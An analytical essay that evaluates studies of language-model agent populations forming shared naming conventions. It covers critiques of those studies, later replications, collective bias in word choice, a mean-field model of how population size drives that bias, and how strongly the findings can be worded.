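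If agents always repeat their first match, a population can get stuck. When one pair matches on F and another on J, and all four agents keep their letters for ever, the population can never agree. The models give almost exactly this strategy when asked how to play, but they do not follow it in the game. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on Q and then met an agent playing M switched to M 94% of the time. A model's answers about a game are therefore a poor guide to how it plays, which also weakens Barrie and Törnberg's test.

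The result on committed agents is less decisive than the reply suggests. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that models following the best-known strategy would stick to the winning convention. But a sensible player whose letter keeps failing to match their partner's would switch to another, and a model could have learned to do that from its training data.

The phrase "observationally equivalent" in the critique's title means that nobody could tell genuine convergence from recitation by the results. This worry is reasonable if agreement is considered alone, but it doesn't fit the other results, because reciting the theory would not explain why the models settled on M in all 40 runs.

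### What the reward supplies

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) raises a different objection, that the researchers supplied the agents' motive. Anagnou and Salge point out that the prompt rewards matching, and that earlier models had already shown that such rewards produce conventions. They argue that the experiment shows language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but does not show which norms they would form without one.

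This limits the claim, but it does not mean that the rules impose agreement. The reward applies to pairs, which could match while the population stayed divided. Some models also fail to reach agreement under the same kind of reward, which suggests that the rules alone do not force it. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a very similar game with 12 smaller models, again using 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. Eight models formed a convention in every run, two did so in 90% of runs, and two never did within 3,000 interactions.

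Small changes to the prompt could reverse these results. Phi-3 stopped forming conventions when Bin Tareaf presented the agents' personas as a table instead of a sentence. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller relative of the model in the original experiment, went from never forming a convention to always forming one when its agents received a self-interested persona.

Bin Tareaf also found that shared preferences can make agreement look more social than it is. In the main runs, every agent saw the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement every time, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth took far longer and reached agreement in only two runs out of three. The original experiment avoided this problem by shuffling the letters.

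### How the size of the population changes the outcome

Flint and colleagues asked whether collective bias depends on the number of agents. They used four models and 11 word pairs, which they chose because earlier research had found models to be sensitive to them.

Running a language model thousands of times per simulation would have been too expensive, so they made a stand-in. With two words, each past interaction has four possible combinations of choices. An agent that remembers up to five interactions therefore has

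$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1{,}365$$

possible memories. For each one, they recorded how likely the language model was to choose each word. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these stored probabilities. In smaller tests, this gave nearly the same results as running the models directly.

They found three ways in which a population's choice can differ from that of a single agent with no memory:

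- Interaction can amplify a preference. Llama 3.1 agents that initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed populations that leaned further that way.
- It can create a preference. GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
- It can override a preference. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more mostly settled on "gay".

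These biases were generally stronger in larger populations. For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" was as follows:

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small population, a few early matches can decide which word wins. In a large one, such accidents cancel out and the agents' lopsided responses decide. Flint and colleagues describe this with a mean-field equation, which ignores chance and follows only the share of agents in each state, as if the population were infinite:

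$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ will have memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. The first term subtracts agents with memory $k$ when they interact again, and the sum adds agents whose latest interaction leaves them with memory $k$.

A simplified case shows how this produces a bias. Suppose agents remember only the last word they heard. Those that last heard A always say A, while those that last heard B say B nine times out of ten and A otherwise. If $x$ is the share that last heard A, the equation becomes

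$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + x + 0.1(1-x) = 0.1(1-x)$$

The share keeps growing until it reaches 1, so a large population always ends up using A. Even a population that had agreed on B would switch to A, much as Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q. Testing the agents' first choices would not reveal this tendency, because those choices could be split evenly between A and B.

Above a critical size, the simulations matched the equation's prediction, and every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. The critical size ranged from two agents (Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White"). For two other pairs of words, large Llama 3.1 populations often failed to agree.

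The university's press release, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* (City St George's), quotes Ariel Flint Ashery as saying "what they do together can't be reduced to what they do alone". This is too strong, because in the later work Flint and colleagues calculated the behaviour of large populations from the responses of single agents and the rule for pairing them. The outcome is still emergent, since it depends on interaction.

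Such an outcome is less clearly a convention. Anagnou and Salge count an outcome as a convention only if similar populations could have settled on something else. They accept the result of the original ten-letter experiment as a norm, though only weakly because of the collective bias. But they say that populations above the critical size don't qualify, because the same word always wins. By the same reasoning, the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations that chose M in all 40 runs are doubtful cases, even with only 24 agents. The 95% interval for their probability of choosing M is 91% to 100%, so Q might still win occasionally.

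### Scoring the claim

| Check | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome defined | Success rate, and the share of runs ending on each letter | Passes |
| Agent-level test | Questions about the rules, thousands of first choices, and responses to early histories | Passes |
| Non-interacting comparison | First choices only | Enough for agreement, incomplete for bias |
| Imposed outcome | A reward for matching in pairs, but no request for wider agreement | Passes, with the reward stated |
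| Cause | Lopsided responses to memory, later confirmed by the mean-field calculation | Good for bias with two options |
| Repetition | 20 to 40 main runs per model, several prompts, and later tests on other models | Passes |
| Human relevance | Similar games with people, but no matched comparison | Weak |

The agents' first choices are an adequate baseline for agreement. If 24 agents choose independently and evenly between two letters, the chance that they all pick the same one is about 1 in 8 million, so the researchers hardly need a separate simulation to rule out unanimous agreement by chance.

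The bias needs a better baseline because it depends on agents having memories. An agent might drift towards M after any series of mismatches, even if its partner chose at random. To test this, a researcher could give agents random letters in place of their partners' choices and count how many choose M after 30 interactions. Choices taken from other runs are usually a good substitute, but they would not work with Llama 3 because every Llama 3 run ended on M.

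The experiment has been repeated thoroughly in populations where any agent can meet any other. Two later studies put the game on networks instead. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) gives each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the probabilities that Flint and colleagues extracted. A claim based on random pairing should not be extended to networks without evidence from studies like these.

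The experiment provides much weaker evidence about people. Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat language models as stand-ins for human participants, though they note "qualitative similarities" with human groups. Both people and these agents can reach agreement by playing in pairs, and a determined minority can sometimes overturn it. But in a comparable experiment with people, the minority had to make up about 25% of the group. Among the language models, only Claude came close to this for both letters, and the figures for the others ranged from 0% to 67%.

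Bin Tareaf's models differed widely too. In the two most easily swayed, committed agents making up 20% of the population overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. In two others, even 40% was not enough. Bin Tareaf rates the formation of conventions as "robust", meaning it survives most changes to the set-up in several families of models, but not as "transferable" to people. Most models still agreed much faster than agents in the classical naming game, which suggests that shared preferences helped them agree.

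### Wording that the evidence permits

"A convention emerged in this population" and "language models form conventions as people do" are different claims, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. A researcher could defend the first in this form:

Agents in populations of 24, all running on the same language model, were paired at random and rewarded for choosing the same letter. With repeated play, the agents in a population came to agree on one of ten letters, though no prompt asked for agreement across the population. In a version with only Q and M, agents on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 chose both letters about equally often at first, but all 40 populations on each model settled on M.

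For the second claim, the evidence permits only a limited comparison:

With several language models, groups of agents can agree on a shared name by playing in pairs, as groups of people can. It is not known whether agents and people do this in the same way. The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention also varies too much between models to be used to predict how people would respond.
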